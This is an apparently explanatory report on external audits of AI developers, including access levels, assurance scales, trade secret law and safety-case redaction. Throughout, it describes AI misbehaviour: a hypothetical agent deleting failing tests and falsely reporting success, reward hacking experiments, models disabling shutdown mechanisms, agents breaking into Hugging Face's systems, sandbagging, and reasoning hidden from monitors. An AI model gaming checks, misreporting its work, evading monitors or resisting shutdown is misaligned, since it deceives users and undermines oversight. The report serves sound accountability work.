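# Access to developers' internal documents and model internals for external audits of AI systems

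## What outsiders need to see in order to explain an AI system's behaviour

In an external audit of an AI system, people outside the company that develops it examine the system or the company. They may test a model before its release, check the developer's claims about it, or investigate after something has gone wrong. The model usually runs on the developer's servers, and the developer holds the records of how staff trained, tested and released it. What auditors can conclude about why a system acted as it did therefore depends heavily on how much of this material the developer shares, or must share by law.

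### The records that training and deployment leave

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, its *weights*, which are set during training. In the first stage, the developer collects a vast body of text and has the model repeatedly predict the next fragment of a passage. After each prediction, the training procedure shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved it. In later stages, people, other models or programs grade the model's answers. For coding tasks, a program often runs tests on the model's code and returns a *reward*, a number that is high when the tests pass. Training then makes whatever earned the reward more likely.

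Developers do not write goals directly into a model's weights, and the model's behaviour can surprise them. After an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users, the company could offer only a hypothesis, that several changes which had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem together. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the case to show how poorly anyone yet understands how training choices lead to behaviour.

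Users rarely interact with the model on its own. The developer puts a *system prompt*, a standing set of instructions, before each conversation and wraps the model in *scaffolding*, ordinary code that feeds it inputs and carries out its commands. With tools such as a browser or a terminal, this system becomes an *agent* that can work through a task in many steps. Many models also write a *chain of thought*, text in which they reason before they act. It is "raw" if nobody has summarised or edited it. A *transcript* records the inputs, reasoning, actions and results of one run.

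Training leaves behind the data, the code that computed the rewards, the transcripts of graded attempts, and *checkpoints* (copies of the model that the developer saved during training). Testing leaves results, including those the developer never published. Deployment leaves logs of use and a history of changes to the prompt and scaffolding. Staff also write messages, risk assessments and release decisions at every stage.

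An investigator who examines only one part of an AI system can easily miss the cause of its behaviour. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company traced this to a modified system prompt, so a complete copy of the weights would not have contained the cause. Some records are also deleted early or never stored. Ezell and colleagues note that, as of 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing.

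### The deleted tests, and three questions about them

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a software firm asks a coding agent to fix a fault in the code that calculates customers' invoices and to "get the test suite passing". Three tests fail. The agent tries several repairs, but none works. It then deletes the three tests, runs the rest, and reports that it has fixed the fault and that all tests pass. The firm releases the code, which overcharges customers for a month before anybody notices.

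The case is invented but plausible. In one probe in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), both test harnesses reported success only because the agent had created a replacement for what it was supposed to use. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists similar shortcuts by coding agents, including edits to the settings that select which tests run. In one transcript, the agent acknowledged a constraint on modifying tests but then wrote a new file into the test folder.

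People who ask "why did it do that?" about such a case are often asking one of three different things:

1. What did the system do? (Which files did it delete, when, and what exactly did it tell the engineer?)
2. What tendency in the model explains the act?
3. What did the developer know or intend? (Had its staff seen deleted tests before release, and what did they decide?)

People can agree on what an AI system did but differ on why it did it. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI first described this as an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research then spent six days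 at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted for one another. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they concluded that the attack seemed mainly an effort to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, and only secondarily, if at all, a hunt for answer keys. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's own investigation process or its planned remedies.

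### Motive-like properties

To avoid assuming an answer to the second question, this report uses *motive-like property* to mean a stable tendency that explains and predicts what a model does across situations. The term does not imply that the model has wants or feelings. The definition follows *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an Alignment Forum post on the forensic study of models, which treats motivations as "simple, easy-to-describe factors" that help explain behaviour in many contexts. A related term is *propensity*, which a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute uses in *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs* to mean what models will try to do.

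An explanation should identify a stable property of the agent, so "the agent pursues a passing score" is worth saying only if it predicts something besides the deletion, for instance that the same agent, given a spreadsheet and an automatic checker, will tamper with the checker. Otherwise it only redescribes one event. There may also be no such property. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* raises the possibility that one circuit in a model drives an action while another represents a negative judgement of it, in which case it would be misleading to attribute a single motive to the model.

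For the deleted tests there are at least three candidate explanations. The agent may have misread the request, and taken "get the suite passing" as leave to remove tests that looked obsolete. It may pursue a passing score, because training rewarded passes however it came by them; the field's name for this is *reward hacking*. Or it may aim to deceive the user, so that the engineer's false belief is what the behaviour serves and no mere by-product. Each leads an investigator to expect different things from the same records:

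| Evidence | Misread the request | Pursues a passing score | Aims to deceive the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | Treats the deletion as allowed | Dwells on what the checker counts | Weighs what the engineer will notice |
| Answer to "did you change any tests?" | Admits it readily | Could go either way | Denies or evades |
| Rerun with a ban on changing tests | Deletion stops | Agent looks for another way to a pass | Depends on the risk of discovery |
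| Rerun where the score counts but nobody reads the report | No change | No change | False report loses its point |
| Training records | Vague tasks, with rewards for removing old tests | Full reward for attempts that tampered with tests | Higher grades for false reports than for honest ones |

None of these rows is decisive, as an experiment similar to the example shows. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. They told the models to follow the specification and not to modify the test file, and that a task counted as accepted when all tests passed. The two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of episodes, Qwen in 69% and DeepSeek in 65%. These three models clearly disclosed the conflict only 27% of the time, though they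 recognised it in their reasoning 95% of the time.

That seems to count against the simplest innocent reading, in which the agent fails to notice the problem. But when Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority over a contradicting test, cheating disappeared in all 280 episodes across seven models. An agent determined to get a passing score by any means should have kept cheating. The result fits better with a model that saw two conflicting instructions and ranked them wrongly, although the researchers added this condition after their registered runs and treat it as exploratory. The result does not explain the silence in the reports. Warning that a human auditor would review every file change had no effect that remained significant after statistical correction, so that finding does not support the deception hypothesis either.

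Task ambiguity also seems to matter in the benchmark *EvilGenie* (2025). Reward hacking was far more common on its ambiguous problems than on its clear ones, though only nine problems were ambiguous and 145 were clear.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more benign explanation. In one, models solving mathematics problems disabled the mechanism that would have shut them down. This looked like self-preservation, but the behaviour stopped when researchers told the models plainly that the shutdown instruction came first. As the post puts it, "behavior underdetermines motivation", meaning that many different tendencies could produce the same act. Investigators therefore need to rerun the episode under altered conditions, which they can do only if someone has kept at least the full transcript and a snapshot of the file system.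 Even then, an exact replay may be impossible if the agent used live outside services.

### Four kinds of access

How much of the table an outsider can fill in depends on access. The usual terms come from Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, who took three of them over from security and software testing and added "outside-the-box":

- *Black-box access* lets the auditor send inputs to the system and see its outputs, and nothing more.
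- *Grey-box access* adds some limited inside information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words.
- *White-box access* lets the auditor read, run and modify the weights and the *activations*, the intermediate numbers that the model computes from the weights as it handles an input. The auditor can also train the model further.
- *Outside-the-box access* covers information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the system: code, documentation, training data, the findings of internal tests.

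Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, where the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy the weights. Each kind of access comes in degrees, which later writers have arranged in scales. Outside-the-box access is separate from access to the model rather than simply a higher level of it. An auditor may have the weights but no documents, and so be unable to inspect the training data, or have documents but no model to test. The raw chain of thought is hard to classify because the model generates it like any other output, but outsiders often cannot see it.

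Casper and colleagues give several reasons why querying a system is not enough, and the deleted tests illustrate most of them. The space of possible inputs is too large to cover, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. An auditor who tries the agent on 500 ordinary bugs may never reproduce a deletion that happens only after repeated failed repairs. Queries also don't show which part of the system caused a behaviour. The model may have been sound but the scaffolding cut off error messages it needed, and from outside this would look the same as a flaw in the model. Finally, a developer that knows the audit questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw.

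Asking an agent why it did something may not reveal the real reason. Casper and colleagues warn that models' accounts of their own decisions tend not to match the process that produced them, and that the gap can be wide. When Ozer and Nti put workplace dilemmas to GPT-5.6 in a separate part of their study, it never endorsed a shortcut, but it went on to cheat in 86% of the coding episodes.

White-box access lets an auditor look for a different kind of evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of a worry that a model panders to its users' politics. Black-box testers can only collect conversations in which it does not. With white-box access, an auditor can check whether any classifier can tell from the model's activations if the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If none can, the model has no apparent basis for pandering, which is stronger reassurance. Casper and colleagues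 base their argument on a survey of techniques and did not run a trial comparing auditors with more and less access, so experiments are needed to show how large the advantage is in practice.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because outputs are concrete evidence about the actual system and show how it would behave in use. That seems right, and the two papers conflict less than their emphases suggest. Even a complete description of the training process would not establish that this agent deletes tests.

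Documents matter most when the question is about people or about causes upstream of the model. According to The Decoder, METR's July 28, 2026 proposal for investigations of this kind says investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier incidents of the same type. For the invented agent, the training data search could be the most informative step. If it found thousands of training attempts that deleted tests and received full reward, the second explanation would become much more plausible, but the search would still not show whether anyone at the company had noticed.

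### Who is asking

The three bodies that most often want such explanations need them for different decisions.

An auditor must judge whether the evidence supports a claim, typically the developer's claim that the system is safe enough or that a fix has worked. That judgement depends heavily on the motive-like property behind the system's behaviour. If an agent deleted tests because it misread the request, a rule that makes it ask before deleting files may be enough. If it deleted them to get a passing score, it may respond to the rule by leaving the tests in place and writing code that recognises them.

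A regulator must decide whether the developer has met its legal duties and whether to order a change. It is less concerned with one firm's invoices than with how often the agent does this across all its users and what the developer did on finding out. Some rules also give individuals a claim to an explanation. Casper and colleagues point to the European Union, where a person harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation, which may in turn support a claim to a remedy.

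A court looks back at one loss and decides who must bear it. Liability rules may require a company to disclose evidence so that claimants can argue their case, and claimants often need that evidence to answer the third question. Suppose the developer's internal evaluations had shown the agent deleting tests in one run in fifty, and a manager had approved the release without warning customers. Documents showing this might be enough for a court to find against the developer, without settling whether the agent had misread its task, gamed it or deceived anyone.

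## How much access supports how much confidence

An auditor who reports that a coding agent does not delete tests may have spent a week sending it faulty code or a year inside the company reading training records. The finding would be worded the same either way. In January 2026, two groups of researchers published scales meant to show this difference. One grades how far outsiders can rely on an audit's conclusions, and the other grades what the developer lets the auditor see.

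### The AI Assurance Levels

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and adviser, launched AVERI, a nonprofit that argues for outside audits of AI companies, and a framework he drew up with more than 30 co-authors (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). The framework has four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. AVERI does not intend to become an audit firm, though Brundage mentions plans for pilot audits in *The Launch of AVERI*.

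The framework calls for auditing the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the company that made it. Brundage's group describes several ways this can happen. A developer may offer auditors its best-behaved model while its staff use a riskier one. It may change the system prompt or add a tool the week after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as part of an agent that takes many steps. A company may also secure its public service well but protect its model weights poorly. At each higher level, the audit closes more of these gaps and relies less on the company's word.

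AAL-1, or limited assurance, takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditors query several versions of one system, read its chain of thought, and can switch off its safety classifiers, the filters that block certain requests and answers. They also get an organisation chart, some company documents, a few interviews and *attestations*, formal statements by the company that something is true. They mostly take these at face value. At this level, auditors can soundly conclude that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. They could easily miss a capability that takes skilled prompting to draw out, or fail to notice that staff ignore a written policy. In the case of the deleted tests, they might reproduce a deletion, but if they asked whether training had rewarded it, they could only pass on the company's answer.

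At AAL-2 (moderate assurance), auditors work for months and rely mainly on what they have checked themselves. They have grey-box access, samples of the training and testing logs, parts of the training data, and records of past incidents and decisions. They also read the company's unredacted *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They rerun some of the company's tests and check that the model they are testing is the one customers use. They can then say that the company ran those tests as described and followed its own rules when it released the model. This should expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results. But the auditors still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them, so they could miss a hidden model or a deliberate cover-up.

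An AAL-3 (high assurance) audit lasts several years. The auditors have white-box access to every model, can see all the training data, and have authority to examine any system or decision. They read internal messages about safety as staff write them, and review large training runs and releases as they happen. They also do *compute accounting*, which means comparing the computing power the company has with what it says it ran. This comparison can support a statement that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. Readers must still trust that the monitoring works as intended and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent.

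Where the stakes are very high, someone who thinks the company would exploit any opening could not accept even that, because the company might have tampered with the monitoring. AAL-4 is meant for this reader. Brundage's group has in mind an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety standards, where an audit would have to convince a rival that expects cheating. Small acts can defeat such an agreement, such as disabling a safety feature or carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. AAL-4 therefore adds logs that reveal tampering, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, and several audit teams working independently of one another. It should catch even fairly small hidden training runs, though not an evasion technique that nobody has thought of. Ordinary auditing offers little help here, since financial audits have a weak record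 of catching deliberate fraud.

For now the group recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. It recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January it judged AAL-1 already feasible and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026. It thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but said both dates were uncertain and depended on significant investment starting soon.

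### The Access Levels and the word "appropriate"

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out a narrower scale for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into computers. The scale describes only what the evaluator receives, which is access to the model, information about it, and time. Each level includes everything in the one below.

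| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release, including to checkpoints and versions without safety training; raw chain of thought; safety filters on or off | Further training on the evaluator's own data; control over how the model picks its words; word probabilities; the filters' responses | Activations and gradients; further training towards any objective; direct access to the filters |
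| Training data | Topics and sources left out; risky topics left in; areas that safety training covered | Nothing | Detailed breakdown of the datasets and how staff selected them |
| Deployment | System prompt, tools and permissions | Tool and data configurations; settings used when the model runs | Design of the agent's scaffolding |
| Company's own tests | Assertions about the results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
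| Safeguards | A list, with their design and performance | Nothing | Filter thresholds, safety datasets, staff access rules |
| Time | At least 20 business days | No extra time | More than 20 business days |

Gradients measure how a small change to each weight would alter the model's output. They help evaluators search for inputs or internal changes that bring out hidden behaviour.

Deeper access can partly make up for a short evaluation period. If the agent deletes tests in one run in 500, an evaluator who samples 500 runs has a 37% chance of seeing no deletion, since (499/500)^500 is about 0.37, and needs about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. With access to word probabilities, the evaluator can pause a run once the repairs have failed and check how likely the model is to begin a delete command, so far fewer runs may give a usable estimate. Charnock and colleagues say that such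 probabilities reduce the variance of results, but warn that one kind of access does not replace another. A *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, can be very hard to find by querying the model, even with the full dataset. An evaluator with one week can read only a small part of a large collection of documents.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but does not define it. It allows for three standards: "best practice", which developers already accept; "the state of the art", which goes beyond that; and "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for releases with a significant jump in capability, and AL3 where the decision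 to release depends on the evaluation. They read the Code as requiring signatories to provide at least AL1, and consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier developers. They caution that meeting "best practice" or "the state of the art" may not be enough to comply, and that people can reasonably read the Code differently.

AL1 is closer to an interpretation of the Code's requirements than to a description of industry practice. The 20 business days come from an appendix to the Code, and evaluators have often had far less, so the figure doesn't reflect what developers commonly do, as "best practice" should. AL1 also includes the design and performance of safety filters because, under the Code, evaluators are expected to judge whether safeguards work. The same paper elsewhere classes this information as "substantial" disclosure, although AL1 is supposed to involve minimal information.

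The two scales also use the same words differently. Charnock and colleagues count raw chain of thought as black-box access, whereas Brundage's group counts it as grey-box. An auditor at AAL-1 can see the model's scores for each possible next word, but an evaluator on the other scale can see the probabilities derived from them only at AL2 and above. An audit report would therefore be more informative if it listed what the auditors could do instead of saying only "grey-box access". The scales differ more in what they let evaluators learn about the company. AL3 lets an evaluator retrain the model at will but includes no right to ask who approved its release.

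### What evaluators had received by January 2026

The access developers gave fell well short of the upper levels of both scales. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given outsiders more than 20 business days with a model. They report that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had one week. External evaluators had also not tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the evidence that these methods uncover more comes from models whose weights are public. In some cases access went deeper, as when OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety classifiers and details of the classifiers' design and known weaknesses.

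Brundage's group surveyed practice as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only black-box access. To the group's knowledge, the deepest work by METR and Apollo had involved testing through an interface, limited internal documents, chains of thought, model versions without safety training, company attestations and one staff interview. OpenAI, for example, attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results, which METR could cite but not check. Evaluators also lost time to low query limits, unannounced changes to the model and faults that surfaced only after hours of testing.

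Kahn is generous to the outside testing that developers already commission when likening it to the first assurance level (AAL-1). Brundage's group counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits, which implies that most earlier work did not qualify.

These surveys predate both the embedded assessments that developers agreed to in autumn 2026 and METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which fits neither scale well. The investigators had six days, far less than the time set for AL1, but they had full transcripts of a company's own evaluation, which belong to AL3. Because they were asking a narrow question about one incident, the transcripts probably mattered more than another three weeks would have.

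### Matching evidence to claims

Neither scale sets out directly which material can test which kind of claim. Applied to the invoice agent from the previous section, they suggest roughly these minimums:

| Claim | Least evidence that can test it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the agent can rewrite a test so that faulty code passes | Black-box queries, with safety filters off | Whether an agent that fails lacks the ability or needed better prompting |
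| Tendency: it deletes failing tests when its repairs fail | Many runs of the deployed version under varied conditions, with complete transcripts | Rare triggers, and different behaviour when the model suspects a test |
| Cause in training: it does so because training rewarded deletions | Graded training attempts with their rewards, and checkpoints from before and after | Whether something else in training had the same effect |
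| Company decision: managers released it knowing about the deletions | Internal test results, dated decision records and staff interviews | Anything the company withheld or never wrote down |

A single success is enough to show that a model has a capability, but repeated failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the evaluator may have prompted badly or the model may be *sandbagging*, deliberately doing worse than it can. This is one reason Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to train the model further, which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. An auditor therefore needs more than the minimum access in the table to support the claim developers most want supported, that a model *cannot* do something dangerous.

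Tendencies depend more on the surrounding system. If the auditor tests the bare model but customers use it with scaffolding, the result may not carry over. At AAL-2, auditors address this by confirming that they are testing the version in use. AL1 gives evaluators the system prompt and a description of the tools, which helps them build a realistic test but does not prove that customers get the same set-up.

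The most obvious gap in the lists concerns claims about training. With AL1 access, an investigator would learn which topics the developer had left out of the data, but this would not help explain deleted tests. AL3 allows controlled searches of the datasets, but Charnock and colleagues designed it for dangerous capabilities and do not list the rewards that individual attempts earned. The samples of training logs at AAL-2 are more useful. However, a sample that contains no rewarded deletions is weak evidence that there were none unless it is large or the auditor chose it, because the developer may have handed over an unrepresentative part of the record.

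### Objections to deeper access

Brundage's group very loosely estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and an audit at either of the two higher levels several million dollars a year. To address cost, the group proposes matching the audit level to the stakes. It expects automation and reusable tools to lower prices, but concedes that auditors may spend the savings on more testing. Developers would also have to supply staff, and a long evaluation can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms, to avoid negotiating each audit from scratch, and a dedicated liaison at the company, but neither would shorten the evaluation itself.

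Leaks are a more serious worry. An evaluator who sees word probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design. Testing the safety filters teaches an evaluator how to get around them, and someone who audits several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues propose confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, access limited to what each task requires, and interfaces or secure facilities that keep the weights on the developer's machines. They conclude that these measures can "likely" control the risk. This is plausible, since other industries protect secrets this way, but white-box access to closed models has no track record against which to test the conclusion.

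They also argue that the benefits of wider access might outweigh its drawbacks because companies often accept outside assessments voluntarily. But companies have mostly accepted shallow access, which shows only that shallow access is worthwhile to them. The stronger case for deeper access is that it lets outsiders find what they would otherwise miss. That benefit goes largely to the public, and a company may have little reason to provide it.

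Brundage's group estimates that the specialist organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff between them, and Kahn notes that the companies under audit can lure qualified people away with lucrative offers. Brundage told him that "dream teams" could combine staff from audit firms, cybersecurity testers, safety nonprofits and universities. The group also wants an accreditation scheme and training for academics. It thinks these measures could soon provide enough auditors for the lower levels across the industry, but admits that auditors could not meet immediate demand for the highest levels. A mixed team would also need someone responsible for the whole audit, so the framework puts a lead auditor in charge.

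Auditors may also be lenient with a company that pays them or controls their future access. Before it collapsed, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Brundage's group would bar lead auditors from owning shares in companies they audit and wants research into other sources of payment, such as insurers or an industry levy. Insurers have an interest in accurate findings, but they also have commercial interests. Kahn reports that AVERI's donors include a specialist AI insurer that writes its own standards.

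Even an honest audit can do harm if people treat three weeks of testing as proof that the whole company is safe. Brundage's group proposes that every report state its assurance level, what it excluded and any access the company refused. Findings would expire when the system changed materially, and auditors would draw unfavourable conclusions from any refusal the company could not justify. These rules are sensible, but labels alone have not worked well in financial auditing, where auditors already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance and much of the public still believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud. The group also suggests that governments specify a required assurance level when they buy AI systems. This seems more promising, because a developer that had passed only a shallow audit would then lose the contract.

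## Trade secrets and the redaction of safety cases

A developer that withholds part of a safety document usually argues that disclosing it would help someone misuse the model or help a competitor. Trade secret law supports the second argument, but only for information that legally qualifies as a trade secret. The law mainly restricts people who take, use or publish a secret, and it seldom entitles a company to withhold one from a government body with the power to demand it.

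### What counts as a trade secret

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue in federal court over a stolen trade secret. The U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) defines the term to cover almost any business or technical information that meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, splits the second condition in two, so jurors decide separately whether the information is secret and whether it is valuable because it is secret.

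The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) has a very similar test. The information must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it or have easy access to it. It must also have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. Both laws allow rivals to discover the same information independently or to work it out by studying a product they obtained lawfully, although in the EU a contract can forbid such study.

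Neither law mentions AI models, and how the tests apply to them depends on the facts. The unpublished weights of a leading model should easily qualify, since developers guard them closely and a rival could use them immediately. Weights that anyone can download are not secret, though the methods used to train them may be. A training method made up entirely of well-known parts can still qualify, because the EU test covers a secret "configuration and assembly" of those parts. Compute figures are less certain to qualify. An exact total may show a rival how efficiently the company trains its models, but a rough total is hardly secret if outsiders can estimate it from public facts.

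The case for treating raw chains of thought as trade secrets depends largely on whether the developer already shows them to users. If it doesn't, a rival could benefit from training a model on a large collection of them. A single transcript, such as one of an invoice agent deleting three tests, would teach a rival much less, so the claim to secrecy is weaker.

Test results may be the hardest information to defend as trade secrets, and they are often what outsiders most want. A finding that an agent deletes tests in one run in fifty would hurt sales, but the US definition requires information to be valuable because other people don't have it. Details of a failed training approach could qualify, because they could help a rival avoid the same mistake, but the agent's failure rate alone is less likely to. The EU directive's preamble is more favourable to the company, because it counts information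 as valuable if its unlawful disclosure would probably harm the holder's business or financial interests. That might cover an embarrassing result. Under the same preamble, however, the holder should also have a legitimate interest in confidentiality, and a wish to hide a known fault is unlikely to count as one.

### Officials and whistleblowers

A voluntary auditor has no right to a company's documents, so the company can refuse access without relying on trade secret law. The law matters once someone has the documents. Under the U.S. Code, a person who received a secret under a duty of confidence and publishes it without consent commits misappropriation, even if they obtained it honestly. An auditor who published a developer's training recipe could therefore face a lawsuit.

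Section 1833 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code exempts otherwise lawful activity by federal, state and local government from the federal trade secret chapter. The EU Trade Secrets Directive leaves intact any rule that requires companies to disclose secrets to the public or to authorities, and treats disclosure as lawful wherever other law requires or allows it. Its preamble applies this to statutory audits, though the auditor may still have to keep the secret. These provisions remove an obstacle to disclosure, but officials still need some other law to give them the power to demand it.

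Employees can also take secrets to officials. Section 1833(b) gives an individual immunity under every federal and state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer could use it after finding thousands of training attempts in which the model deleted tests and earned full reward, if the engineer suspects that the developer has misled customers unlawfully. The immunity also covers secrets disclosed in court documents filed under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants, or they lose the right to extra damages and legal fees from anyone they failed to tell.

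The immunity does not cover a leak to a journalist or excuse breaking into files the engineer had no right to open. It also requires a suspected violation of law, so it does not protect someone who finds a dangerous model at a company that has broken no law.

*California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on developers of the most powerful models, fills part of that gap. It protects "covered employees", whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the act, or use a contract or policy to stop them from doing so. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the authority to act. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear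 and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The threshold for a catastrophe is high, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. An outside auditor does not appear to be a covered employee, whereas the federal immunity applies to any individual. California also exempts these reports from its public records law, so an employee's warning may reach a regulator without the public learning of it, except through anonymised annual summaries that begin in 2027.

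European law is less restrictive about who may receive the information. Under the directive, courts must dismiss a trade secret claim against someone who revealed misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity in order to protect the general public interest, and this exception has no list of approved recipients.

### How a redaction can break a safety case

A safety case has four parts. The *claim* is what the developer wants readers to accept, the *evidence* is what its staff observed, the *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and the *assumptions* are whatever else must be true for that reasoning to work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) lists the usual arguments in safety cases for frontier AI: the model lacks a dangerous ability, safeguards would prevent harm even if it had that ability, or the model is unlikely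 to attempt harm.

In a made-up safety case for the invoice agent, the developer claims that the agent will delete a failing test without detection in fewer than one task in 10,000. The agent deleted tests in 6 of 3,000 trial runs, or 0.2%. A monitoring program caught 192 of 200 deletions that staff had planted, so it missed 4%. The developer multiplies the two rates (0.002 × 0.04) to get 0.00008, or one task in 12,500.

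The case assumes that the trials resemble customers' work, that the agent behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test, and that the monitor catches real deletions as reliably as planted ones. If the monitor reads the agent's chain of thought, the case also assumes that training has not taught the agent to leave its intentions out of that reasoning.

| What the developer withholds | What a reader can still do | Effect on the argument |
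|---|---|---|
| The monitor's code and instructions | Check its catch rate and the multiplication | Still checkable |
| The text of the trial tasks, with a description of their type and difficulty in its place | Judge roughly whether they resemble real work | Mostly checkable |
| The counts, leaving only "0.2%" and "96%" | Repeat the multiplication, but not work out the margin of error | Seriously weakened |
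| A note that training penalised suspicious reasoning | Nothing, because the reader does not know there is a problem | Broken |

The counts matter because six deletions are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the true rate were 0.4%, the developer would still see six or fewer deletions in 3,000 runs about one time in twenty. At that rate, with 4% of deletions missed, there would be 1.6 undetected deletions per 10,000 tasks, which is over the limit. A reader who has only the percentages cannot tell how small the margin is.

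The last redaction does more damage, because the withheld fact is evidence against the claim and readers cannot infer it from the rest of the document. The developer could fix most of this without revealing its methods by stating that training put some pressure on the chain of thought, marking where details are omitted, and explaining how far the conclusion depends on them.

### Anthropic's 2025 report and METR's review

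The same kind of training pressure became an issue in a real safety case in 2025. Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk from its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low, but not completely negligible". *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes six months of work that drew on information from hundreds of people.

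Anthropic based much of its case on the claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across interactions. The company then examined nine ways the model could cause disaster, such as planting weaknesses in code or corrupting its successors' training data, and considered whether its monitoring would catch each kind of attempt.

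METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes in unusual detail what an outside reviewer received. From August 20, a small METR team had the draft report in both redacted and unredacted form. It also had a draft review by Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team, samples from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and internal evidence about the model's ability to act autonomously. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel and speak to Apollo Research about its tests of an early version of the model.

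METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its assessment would depend on. Two of these were that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability and that the model had not been penalized for writing about deception or reward hacking in its chain of thought. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers. To check for misrepresentation, it asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, but it had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account had no substantial inconsistencies with the answers.

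METR also asked for more detail, in writing and in calls, about five subjects:

- how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors
- a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model
- how Anthropic had calculated the growth in computing power between models
- how much training might have distorted the chain of thought
- whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it

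Anthropic revised parts of its safety case after the fourth question. It had first indicated that training put negligible pressure on the chain of thought, but when METR asked for details, it investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that training had probably discouraged its models from revealing harmful information in their reasoning, and said that METR had received further details.

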